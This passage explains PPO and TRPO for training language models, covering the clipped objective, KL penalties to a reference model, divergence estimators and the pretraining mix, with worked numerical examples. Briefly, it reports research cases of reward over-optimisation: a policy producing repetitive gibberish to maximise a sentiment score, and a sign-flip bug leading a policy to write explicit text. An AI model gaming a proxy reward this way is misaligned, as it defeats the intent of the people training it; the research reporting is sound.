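| Seaquest | 28,010 | 1,705 | 2,995 | 1,909 | 788 |
| Space Invaders | 3,690 | 581 | 692 | 568 | 450 |

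These results are much weaker than those for the robots. Single-path TRPO beat deep Q-learning on four of the seven games, some narrowly, and UCC-I beat both versions of TRPO on every game. Each TRPO score comes from a single run, and the researchers warn that performance varied substantially from run to run. They claim only that the same general method that had taught robots to walk also got reasonable scores on Atari games, without features designed for them.

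### What the method costs

TRPO makes one policy update per batch, and each update requires the Fisher-vector products, the conjugate gradient iterations and the line search in addition to the gradient. This was practical for networks with thousands of weights, including the robot policies that Christiano and colleagues trained from human preferences. For a network with billions of weights, each conjugate gradient iteration requires differentiating through a gradient computation, and the method must store several extra vectors, each as long as the full list of weights.

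In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues call TRPO "relatively complicated" and note that it does not work with dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of the network on each pass. Dropout makes the network's output probabilities vary between passes even when the weights stay the same. The measured KL divergence then includes random noise as well as the effect of the update, so a limit of 0.01 nats no longer reliably bounds that effect.

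The other is parameter sharing. Many designs use one network for both the policy and the value estimate, so that each benefits from what the other learns about the input. TRPO's constrained step covers only the policy. In OpenAI's teaching code, a separate value network takes 80 ordinary gradient steps after each policy update. If the two shared weights, those steps would also change the policy, without any limit on how far. OpenAI's 2017 announcement of PPO mentions the same difficulty with auxiliary losses, which are extra training targets that help a network interpret images. Schulman and colleagues wanted PPO to match TRPO's reliability using only ordinary gradients, which would remove the second-order computation and allow shared networks.

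## The clipped ratio: how PPO replaces the constraint

PPO keeps TRPO's surrogate objective and still aims to stay close to the sampling policy. It drops the limit on KL divergence, and with it the Fisher matrix, the conjugate gradient method and the line search. Instead, PPO changes the objective so that large moves away from the sampling policy bring no further gain, then maximises it with an ordinary gradient optimiser. Schulman and colleagues say this takes only a few lines of code to add to a plain policy gradient program. But no theorem like TRPO's covers the new objective, and the basic algorithm never checks how far the policy has moved.

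### The clip and the minimum

Write $w_t(\theta)$ for the probability ratio of the action sampled at step $t$. (The PPO paper writes $r_t$, which is also the usual symbol for a reward.) Apart from a constant, TRPO's surrogate is the batch average of $w_t \hat{A}_t$. PPO maximises

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(w_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\;\; \text{clip}(w_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big].$$

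The clip function returns the ratio if it lies between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and otherwise returns the nearer edge of that band. (This $\epsilon$ is unrelated to the $\epsilon$ in TRPO's bounds.) Schulman and colleagues suggest $\epsilon = 0.2$, which gives a band from 0.8 to 1.2. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for $\epsilon$.

The clip removes the incentive to change a token's probability too much. For a token with a positive advantage, the unclipped objective keeps rising as the token becomes more likely, while the clipped objective stops rising at a ratio of 1.2. Beyond that point the objective is flat, so the token contributes no gradient. For a token with a negative advantage, the clipped objective likewise stops rising once the ratio falls below 0.8.

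Taking the minimum prevents a problem that clipping alone would create. All tokens share the same weights, so an update made for other tokens can halve the probability of a good one. Its ratio is then 0.5, which the clip raises to 0.8. The clipped term is therefore constant at $0.8\,\hat{A}_t$ and provides no gradient to restore the token's probability. The unclipped term, $0.5\,\hat{A}_t$, is lower, so the minimum selects it, and its gradient can raise the probability again. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, tested the objective without the minimum on simulated robotics tasks, and it failed on every one.

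Because of the minimum, $L^{\text{CLIP}}$ never exceeds the unclipped surrogate. Schulman and colleagues call it a pessimistic estimate, and in their introduction they describe it as a lower bound on the policy's performance. The lower-bound claim is too strong, because the surrogate can itself overestimate performance. In the "Buenos Aires" example, the update that left the surrogate unchanged while the true score fell has ratios of 1.2 and 0.8. Both are within the band, so clipping has no effect and $L^{\text{CLIP}}$ is unchanged too.

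### When the gradient vanishes

The table works through the four cases outside the band, with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and advantages of +1 and −1.

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Objective | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None (zero) |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Raises the probability |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Lowers the probability |
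| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None (zero) |

The gradient vanishes only if the ratio has left the band in the direction that pays, which is up for a good token and down for a bad one. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) puts this in one line:

$$\nabla_\theta L^{\text{CLIP}} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[w_t\,\hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\cdot \mathbb{1}_t\Big],$$

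where $\mathbb{1}_t$ is 1 if the ratio is inside the band or has moved against the advantage, and 0 otherwise.

The corrections scale with $w_t$, so a bad token whose ratio has risen to 1.5 gets a push of strength 1.5, while a good token whose ratio has fallen to 0.5 gets a push of only 0.5. The clip also limits how high the objective for a single token can go, but not how low, so a bad token with a ratio of 10 contributes the full −10.

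A token's probability ratio can move further outside the clipping range even when its own gradient is zero, because the gradients of other tokens also change the policy. OpenAI's teaching page *Proximal Policy Optimization* warns that the new policy can still end up too far from the old one, so OpenAI's code stops the update early if the average KL divergence from the old policy passes a threshold.

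In the Australian example, the sampling policy answers "Canberra" with probability 0.6 and "Sydney" with probability 0.4. As "Canberra" becomes more likely, samples of "Sydney" stop contributing once the probability of "Canberra" passes 0.68 and that of "Sydney" drops below 0.32. Samples of "Canberra" stop contributing when its probability reaches 0.72. At that point the KL divergence from the sampling policy is about 0.033 nats, and the objective is flat beyond it.

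The band is relative, so it allows a rare token very little absolute movement. A token with probability 0.01 reaches the ceiling at 0.012. If there is only one alternative token, this change is a KL divergence of about 0.0002 nats, whereas TRPO with a limit of 0.01 nats would let it rise to about 0.03. A token whose probability is above 0.83 cannot reach the ceiling, because 1.2 times its probability is more than 1.

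This matters more for text than for robot control, because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, most of them unlikely at any given point. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the tokens that most often reached the upper clipping limit when a 4-billion-parameter model was trained with a PPO-style loss. Many were ordinary symbols and words such as "the", but the list also includes "Wait", "Instead" and "Since", words that mark a change of course or an inference.

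### The first step on a batch

At the start of each batch the policy and the sampling policy are the same, so every ratio is 1 and lies inside the band. The sampling policy's probabilities are fixed, so by the log-derivative trick the gradient of the ratio there is

$$\nabla_\theta w_t = w_t\, \nabla_\theta \log w_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{at } \theta = \theta_{\text{old}},$$

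and the gradient of the clipped objective becomes $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat{A}_t]$. That is the ordinary policy gradient. PPO's first step on a batch is therefore the step that REINFORCE with the same advantages would take, and clipping can matter only from the second step onwards. If a program takes one step per batch, the value of $\epsilon$ makes no difference at all.

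PPO implementations usually split a batch into minibatches and take one gradient step on each. The first step changes the policy, so the ratios on the second minibatch differ from 1 even if the program uses each sample only once.

Schulman and colleagues computed the objectives along a straight line from the old weights to the new ones for the first update on the simulated one-legged hopper. The clipped objective peaked at the new weights, about 0.02 nats from the sampling policy, and fell beyond them. The peak therefore came at about the update size that TRPO would impose by a limit, though this was only one update on one task.

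### The full loop

1. Run the sampling policy, often in several copies of the environment at once, and record each action with its probability. For a language model, this means generating responses to a set of prompts.

2. Estimate the advantage of every action. The usual method, generalized advantage estimation, relies on a second network that predicts the reward still to come.

3. Shuffle the batch into minibatches and take one gradient step on $L^{\text{CLIP}}$ for each. Go through the whole batch several times. Each pass is called an epoch. The advantages and the recorded probabilities stay fixed throughout, and only the ratios change.

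4. Discard the batch, make the updated policy the new sampling policy, and start again.

The robotics tests in the PPO paper used batches of 2,048 simulated steps, minibatches of 64 and 10 epochs. That makes 32 gradient steps per epoch and 320 per batch, whereas TRPO takes one carefully computed step per batch. Each run lasted a million simulated steps, as much data as the 2015 TRPO experiments used for a single update of the hopper policy.

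A program can train the policy and the value estimate in one network by adding their objectives together:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}} - c_1\,\big(V_\theta(s_t) - V_t^{\text{target}}\big)^2 + c_2\, S[\pi_\theta](s_t),$$

averaged over the batch. The second term penalises errors in the predicted value. The third, $S$, is the entropy of the policy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more actions, so adding it discourages the policy from settling on one action too early. This gives PPO the parameter sharing that TRPO could not easily offer. The clip covers only the first term, however, so the value term can still move the policy through the shared weights. Schulman and colleagues used the combined objective for Atari games, with $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 0.01$. Their robotics tests had separate networks and no entropy term.

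### The variant with a KL penalty

The PPO paper also describes a second version, which goes back to the penalty in TRPO's theorem:

$$L^{\text{KLPEN}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[w_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

Choosing $\beta$ is difficult because the right value depends on the scale of the rewards. In the Australian example, this objective is highest when the probability of "Canberra" is about 0.77 with $\beta = 1$, or about 0.67 with $\beta = 3$. If every reward were ten times larger, the maximum with $\beta = 1$ would move to 0.96. The clipped objective would still become flat at 0.72, because the edges of the band do not depend on the size of the advantages.

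Schulman and colleagues therefore let the program adjust $\beta$ after each update, by comparing the update's KL divergence with a target set by the user. If the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target, $\beta$ doubles. If it is less than the target divided by 1.5, $\beta$ halves. For a target of 0.01 nats, these thresholds are 0.015 and about 0.0067 nats. The new coefficient applies only to the next update, so the rule does not correct an update that has already gone too far. Schulman and colleagues found that such updates were rare and that the method was not very sensitive to the factors 1.5 and 2 or to the starting value of $\beta$.

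PPO's KL penalty applies to the divergence from the sampling policy, which is zero at the start of every batch. The reference penalty in RLHF applies to the divergence from the frozen reference model, but papers write $\beta$ for both coefficients. Ouyang and colleagues used a clip range of 0.2 relative to the sampling policy and a reference penalty with $\beta = 0.02$ relative to the supervised model in the same training run.

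A penalty grows smoothly with distance and pulls the policy back, while clipping only removes the gradient that would move it further away. Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, proved that the clipped objective has exactly the same gradient as a KL-type objective with a separate coefficient for each sample. The coefficient is zero for every sample that still has a gradient under clipping, and for the others it exactly cancels the gradient. This is close to a restatement of the clip, and the coefficient is negative for good tokens, which a real penalty's would not be. But it does make clear that a penalty with a single $\beta$ applies to all samples alike, while clipping affects only those that have gone too far.

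### The tests of 2017

Schulman and colleagues compared the objectives on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds each. They scored each run by its average reward over the last 100 episodes and rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. The table shows each setting's average score over its 21 runs.

| Restraint on the update | Best score | Other scores |
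|---|---|---|
| Clip | 0.82 ($\epsilon = 0.2$) | 0.76 ($\epsilon = 0.1$), 0.70 ($\epsilon = 0.3$) |
| KL penalty, $\beta$ adjusted to a target | 0.74 (target 0.01) | 0.71 (target 0.03), 0.68 (target 0.003) |
| KL penalty, $\beta$ fixed | 0.72 ($\beta = 3$) | 0.71 ($\beta = 1$), 0.69 ($\beta = 10$), 0.62 ($\beta = 0.3$) |
| None | −0.39 | |

The results show most clearly that some restraint is necessary when a program takes hundreds of steps on one batch. Even the worst penalty scored 0.62, compared with −0.39 with no restraint. The gap is this large partly because one task, a running robot called the half cheetah, made the average without restraint negative. If the other six tasks had scores of zero or more, the half cheetah must have averaged −2.7 or lower.

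The case for clipping over a KL penalty is weaker. The best clipping setting beat the best adaptive penalty by 0.08, but changing $\epsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered clipping's score by 0.12, below the best settings of both the fixed and adaptive penalties. The reported scores also come from the same runs used to choose the best settings, and the paper's table has no error bars.

Later comparisons suggest that the difference between clipping and the penalty depends on the task. Wang and colleagues tested both on six tasks with ten seeds each. The adaptive penalty scored somewhat higher on three of them, but on the hardest, a humanoid with 17 controls, clipping averaged 6,621 and the penalty 3,612. Colletti and Holzinger, using five seeds, found that the methods were close on the easier tasks, but on a four-legged robot clipping scored 2,193, the adaptive penalty 159 and the fixed penalty 16.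 But they had tuned all the methods only on easier tasks, so a better penalty setting for the robot may exist.

In the PPO paper, clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ also beat tuned versions of TRPO and several other methods on almost all of the seven tasks. "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" also compares PPO on 49 Atari games with A2C, a simpler policy gradient method, and ACER, a more complicated one that reuses old data. It counts how many games each method won, with results averaged over three runs.

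| Measure | PPO | ACER | A2C | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward over all of training | 30 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward over the last 100 episodes | 19 | 28 | 1 | 1 |

The first measure favours fast learning, and the second favours a good final policy. PPO therefore learned faster on most games, but ACER more often finished ahead. Win counts also leave out the size of the margins, which were very large in some games. In Kangaroo, PPO's final score was 9,929 and ACER's was 50, while in Video Pinball ACER reached 156,226 and PPO 37,389. OpenAI said in its announcement that PPO "almost matches" ACER on Atari while being far simpler. The Atari comparison did not include TRPO.

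### From robots to language models

The surrogate becomes less reliable as the ratios move away from 1, and clipping addresses this problem for both text and robots. The 2017 tests are good evidence that heavy reuse of a batch needs a restraint like clipping, but much weaker evidence about how wide the clipping range should be for a language model. Schulman and colleagues chose 0.2 from three values, using robot policies with two hidden layers of 64 units. Ouyang and colleagues later used the same value for models with up to 175 billion parameters.

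Language model training has also typically involved much less data reuse. Ouyang and colleagues split each batch of 512 responses into 8 minibatches and went through it once, taking 8 gradient steps compared with 320 for the robot policies. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which follows an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text, uses four passes over each batch of 512 without splitting it, so the first of its four steps is an ordinary policy gradient step. Lambert describes one to four steps per batch as common practice.

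*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found that more than one epoch per batch destabilised training, and settled on one. Its default was 64 prompts per batch with minibatches of 64. With one response per prompt, that gives a single gradient step per batch, so the clip has no effect. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) reports that the clip is rarely active on fresh data, because most ratios stay near 1. We therefore can't assume that the large gap found in 2017 between clipping and no restraint holds in these setups, where the clip can affect far fewer steps.

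The robot and Atari policies also started from random weights, so they had no earlier abilities to lose, and the tests did not need a reference model. A language model already has nearly all of its knowledge when reinforcement learning starts, and an update that raises the reward can damage that knowledge.

The reward also differed, because a simulator computed it exactly and the researchers judged the finished policies by it. A policy that found an unexpected way to score highly would have counted as a success. The tests therefore could not show what happens when PPO maximises a reward model that only approximates human judgment.

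## Fitting PPO to text: the penalty for leaving the reference model

Training a language model with PPO requires deciding what counts as an action and when the reward arrives. Most RLHF implementations also combine PPO's clipping, which affects how fast the policy changes, with the reference penalty, which affects the policy that training aims for.

### A response as an episode

Each token is an action, and an episode ends when the policy produces an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. The policy receives the score only at the end. The discount factor stays at 1 because a response can go wrong at its first word. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first token of a 500-token response would get credit for less than 1% of the score. Lambert thinks discounting may become relevant again for models that take many separate actions, such as running code or browsing the web.

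Reward models give unpredictable scores to responses cut off at the length limit. Lambert solves this by scoring only responses that end properly and penalizing the others.

The whole response can also count as a single action. This makes the task a bandit problem, in which each episode has one action and one reward. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the policy gradient is the same in both views if every token gets the same credit.

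The two views differ once training reuses a batch. In the "Buenos Aires" example, the token-level surrogate fell short of the true score by 0.04 when both probabilities rose from 0.5 to 0.7. If the whole response counts as one action, its ratio is $0.49/0.25 = 1.96$, and $0.25 \times 1.96$ gives the true score of 0.49. But this ratio is very noisy for long responses, and PPO normally clips each token's ratio separately. Ouyang and colleagues call their set-up a bandit environment but subtract a penalty at every token, so in practice the two views mix.

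### What the penalty is for

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. They used PPO with the reward

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

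where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model (they write $\rho$) and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log ratio is the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$.

Ziegler and colleagues give three purposes for the penalty:

- It works as an entropy bonus, which discourages the policy from settling on a few responses.
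- It keeps the policy from moving too far from the range in which the reward model is valid. A reward model that learned from the reference model's text may be wrong about very different text.
- In the style tasks it is part of the task itself. Labelers judged only the style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The last purpose mattered a great deal. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy on an automatic sentiment score without the penalty, it produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Replacing the penalty with an ordinary entropy bonus also led to gibberish, since a policy can have high entropy and still write nonsense.

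The penalty does not correct a wrong reward. In one run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, but the policy still had an incentive to stay close to natural language. The researchers had told labelers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write such text fluently, regardless of the prompt.

### One penalty per token, one score at the end

Because the log-probability of a response is a sum over tokens, the penalty splits into a part for each token. The reward at token $t$ is

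$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

and the last token also receives the reward model's score. Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$, the score is 1 and the policy answers the question about Australia's capital with "It is Canberra" and an end-of-text token.

| Token | Policy | Reference | Log ratio | Reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.223 | 0.022 | 0.953 |
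| is | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.931 |
| Canberra | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.288 | −0.029 | 0.931 |
| End of text | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.405 | 1 − 0.041 | 0.959 |

The penalty for the whole response is 0.047. "It" gets a small bonus because the policy gives it a lower probability than the reference model does. Individual penalties can therefore be negative, but their average over the policy's responses cannot be.

Without the penalty, every return would be 1. With it, each token's return includes its own penalty and those of later tokens, but not those of earlier tokens, which it cannot affect. Lambert contrasts this with methods that compute one advantage per response, which subtract the total penalty from the score and so penalize all tokens equally.

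### The best policy under the penalty

The penalised objective has an exact solution. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof, which amounts to collecting the terms under one logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Dividing the numerator by its sum over all responses, $Z$, turns it into a probability distribution:

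$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective then equals $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective. Under $\pi^*$, the probability of each response is its probability under the reference model times a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

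Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0 and 2. At $\beta = 1$ the weights are $0.9 \times 1$ and $0.1 \times e^2 \approx 0.74$, so the higher-scoring answer gets a probability of about 0.45.

| $\beta$ | Probability of the better answer | Expected score | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
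| 2 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | almost 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

The reward model's zero point does not matter here, because $Z$ cancels any constant added to all the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ means little unless the scale of the rewards is also given. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's responses. Ouyang and colleagues only shifted theirs, so that the labelers' answers had an average score of 0.

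With the $\beta$ of 0.02 that Ouyang and colleagues used, a one-point lead multiplies the odds by $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. The best policy would then almost always give the highest-scoring response, even if the reference model very rarely does. A real training run stops long before that. In a controlled test with a known reward and a smaller model, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum by reweighting many samples from the reference model. After two million episodes, PPO was still well short of this optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. The formula therefore describes the policy that training aims for, but the policy it produces also depends on how long training runs.

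### The penalty as Bayesian inference

The formula for $\pi^*$ can be read as Bayes' rule, with a prior times a likelihood, divided by a normalising constant. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence. Their derivation requires scores that are never positive, so that $e^{r}$ can be a probability. Shifting the scores in the two-answer case to −2 and 0 gives likelihoods of 0.135 and 1. Multiplying by the prior gives 0.122 and 0.1, so the better answer's share is again 0.45. In this reading, $\beta$ sets the strength of the evidence, and a strong penalty means a modest update, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes it.

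Korbak and colleagues use this to explain why the penalty is needed even if the reward is perfect. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or spreads it over several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse. Nobody wants a model that can write only one story, even if it is the best story. They conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models, because fitting the model to a target distribution is what works.

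The equivalence is exact, but we can learn less about practice from it than the title of their paper suggests. When $\beta$ is small compared with the gaps between scores, the target distribution is itself nearly collapsed, so the penalty alone does not guarantee variety. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their view gives little guidance on choosing settings and does not yet explain why expected reward in one large experiment rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

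### Two distances

PPO with a reference penalty restricts the policy's distance from two earlier models.

| | Clipping | Reference penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the policy with | The sampling policy | The reference model |
| Point of comparison | Changes with each batch | Stays fixed |
| Purpose | Keep the surrogate objective reliable | Limit the total change |
| Usual place | The loss, through the probability ratio | The reward |
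| Effect on the best policy | None | Moves it towards the reference model |

Suppose in the two-answer case that each batch raises the better answer's probability by a fifth, to the edge of the clipping band. The probability goes from 0.1 to 0.12, then to 0.144, and reaches about 0.43 after eight batches. With $\beta = 1$ it then settles near 0.45, because beyond that point the penalty outweighs the extra score. A band half as wide would roughly double the number of batches, but the probability would settle at the same value. Without the penalty, the probability would keep rising towards 1 even with clipping.

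*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing PPO as one approximate optimiser for the KL-regularised objective and clipping as a way to limit the size of updates. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) object that PPO handles the reference penalty in an ad hoc way, by adding it to the reward of a general-purpose algorithm. They derived a method from the penalised objective itself. On summarisation and dialogue, it optimised that objective about as well as PPO, but its responses won more often when another language model judged them.

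The two distances also differ greatly in size. The PPO update on the simulated hopper moved the policy about 0.02 nats from the sampling policy. Ziegler and colleagues let their sentiment policy move 10 nats from the reference model over a 24-token continuation, or about 0.4 nats per token. At 10 nats, a typical response is roughly 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model.

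### Adjusting the penalty during training

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. (Runs that had all reached the optimum would have had the same divergence.) For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let the program adjust $\beta$ towards it:

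$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t).$$

With a target of 10 nats, a measured divergence of 9 gives an error of −0.1 and lowers $\beta$ by 1%. A divergence of 15 gives an error of 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2, so $\beta$ rises by 2%. This is the largest change possible in one adjustment, and doubling $\beta$ takes 35 adjustments of that size. The adaptive penalty in the PPO paper doubles $\beta$ in one step, but a slow controller is better suited to drift from the reference model, which builds up over many batches.

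The targets were 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness. For summaries, the researchers kept $\beta$ fixed at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

### Estimating the divergence

An exact KL divergence between two language models would need a sum over every possible response, so programs estimate it from samples. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, discusses the estimators that most implementations use. For a token sampled from the policy, let $q = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$. Then

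$$k_1 = -\log q, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log q)^2, \qquad k_3 = q - 1 - \log q.$$

The first is the log ratio from the penalty above. It is correct on average but noisy, and *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) points out that it can give a negative estimate, although the KL divergence is never negative. The second is never negative and has less noise, but has some bias. The third is also never negative, and it has no bias because $q$ averages exactly 1 over the policy's samples, so adding $q - 1$ leaves the average of $k_1$ unchanged.

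In the Australian example, suppose the policy gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.2, while the reference model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The true divergence is 0.0915 nats.

| Estimator | "Canberra" | "Sydney" | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.288 | −0.693 | 0.0915 | 0.392 |
| $k_2$ | 0.041 | 0.240 | 0.0812 | 0.080 |
| $k_3$ | 0.038 | 0.307 | 0.0915 | 0.108 |

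The advantage of $k_3$ holds only while the policy and the reference model are fairly close. If the policy gives a sampled token a probability of 0.001 and the reference model gives it 0.1, $k_1$ is −4.6 and $k_3$ is 94.

### In the reward or in the loss

A good estimate of the divergence does not guarantee a good estimate of its gradient. The policy affects the average of an estimator $k$ both through the formula for $k$ and through which responses it samples, so the gradient has two parts:

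$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \nabla_\theta k\big].$$

When the penalty is in the reward, as in Ziegler et al. and Ouyang et al., the program treats it as a constant and computes only the first part of the gradient. Automatic differentiation computes only the second part when the penalty is a separate term in the loss. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO without a value model, popularized putting the penalty in the loss, usually with $k_3$.

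In the example, one parameter again controls the policy. The true gradient of the divergence is 0.157. Because it is positive, the penalty pulls the probability of "Canberra" back down towards 0.6.

| Estimator | Average gradient, in the reward | Average gradient, in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.157 | 0 |
| $k_2$ | −0.032 | 0.157 |
| $k_3$ | −0.043 | 0.200 |

In the loss, $k_1$ has no effect on average and only adds noise. In the reward, $k_3$ pushes the policy the wrong way in this example. The two models disagree most about "Sydney", so $k_3$ penalizes that answer most and makes it even rarer, although the policy already gives it too little probability. In the loss, $k_3$ moves the policy in the right direction, but its gradient is that of a different quantity, the divergence from the reference model to the policy.

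Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss by training two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The results fit the analysis well. Several runs became unstable with $k_1$ in the loss, and $k_3$ in the reward made training collapse partly or completely at every value of $\beta$ they tried. The other two combinations were stable, and $k_1$ in the reward gave better models than $k_3$ in the loss. At $\beta = 0.05$, the average relative gain was about 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for the Qwen model, and 16% and 4% for the Llama model. They used REINFORCE with a simple baseline instead of PPO, which isolates the effect of the penalty but leaves out clipping and batch reuse.

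Reusing a batch creates another problem for a penalty in the loss, because the tokens then come from an older policy. According to the documentation for the machine-learning library PyTorch, $k_3$ is still never negative on such tokens, but it no longer estimates either KL divergence. A penalty in the reward avoids this problem because the program computes it once per batch, using the probabilities of the policy that generated the tokens.

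### Why many reasoning recipes dropped the penalty

Lambert reports that the penalty has become less common as training has shifted from human preferences to problems with checkable answers, and that many recipes for reasoning models turn it off. *A Brief Analysis of KL Approximation Methods* (Hu, 2025) gives DAPO as an example of such a recipe.

The reasons Ziegler and colleagues gave for the penalty help explain the change. A reward model becomes unreliable when the policy's text changes, but a program that compares an answer with the known solution does not, so there is less reason to stay near the reference model. Staying near it also limits how much the policy can learn. If a correct answer earns 1 and the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time, the best policy solves it only 23% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 76% at $\beta = 0.3$, and over 99.9% at $\beta = 0.1$. Shah and colleagues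 found that lower values of $\beta$ gave higher scores. Without the penalty, the training program also no longer has to keep the reference model in memory and run it on every response.

The penalty can still be useful with a perfect checker. Shah and colleagues trained on responses from policies several updates old, which saves time but makes training less stable. A small penalty of $\beta = 0.005$ stabilised runs that were unstable without one. With a learned reward model, the main argument for the penalty is still that it limits over-optimisation, and how much it does so has to be measured.

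### Mixing in pretraining text

Ouyang and colleagues ran into a problem that the reference penalty did not solve. After PPO, their models did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing the likely continuation of a passage) and translation from French to English. They call this loss of ability an "alignment tax". Their remedy, PPO-ptx, adds a term for ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data:

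$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] + c\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining data}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big].$$

The new term rewards the policy for giving a high probability to the pretraining text, as GPT-3's original training did. For each minibatch, the program computes the PPO gradient and the pretraining gradient, multiplies the pretraining gradient by $c = 27.8$, and adds the two. Training used eight times as many pretraining examples as PPO episodes. In the paper, "InstructGPT" means the models trained this way unless otherwise noted.

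PPO-ptx reduced the performance losses on all these benchmarks and beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, with little change in how labelers rated the models. It still did worse than GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Raising $\beta$ was a simpler alternative, but it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored performance on DROP and SQuAD. Using GPT-3 as the reference model gave similar results.

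A likely reason is that the reference penalty measures drift only on the policy's own responses to the training prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers. Customers seldom ask for anything like a reading comprehension test, so the policy can lose that skill while the penalty barely rises. The pretraining term covers a much wider range of text, including kinds that are rare in the prompts.

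## Scoring each token: the value model and its replacements

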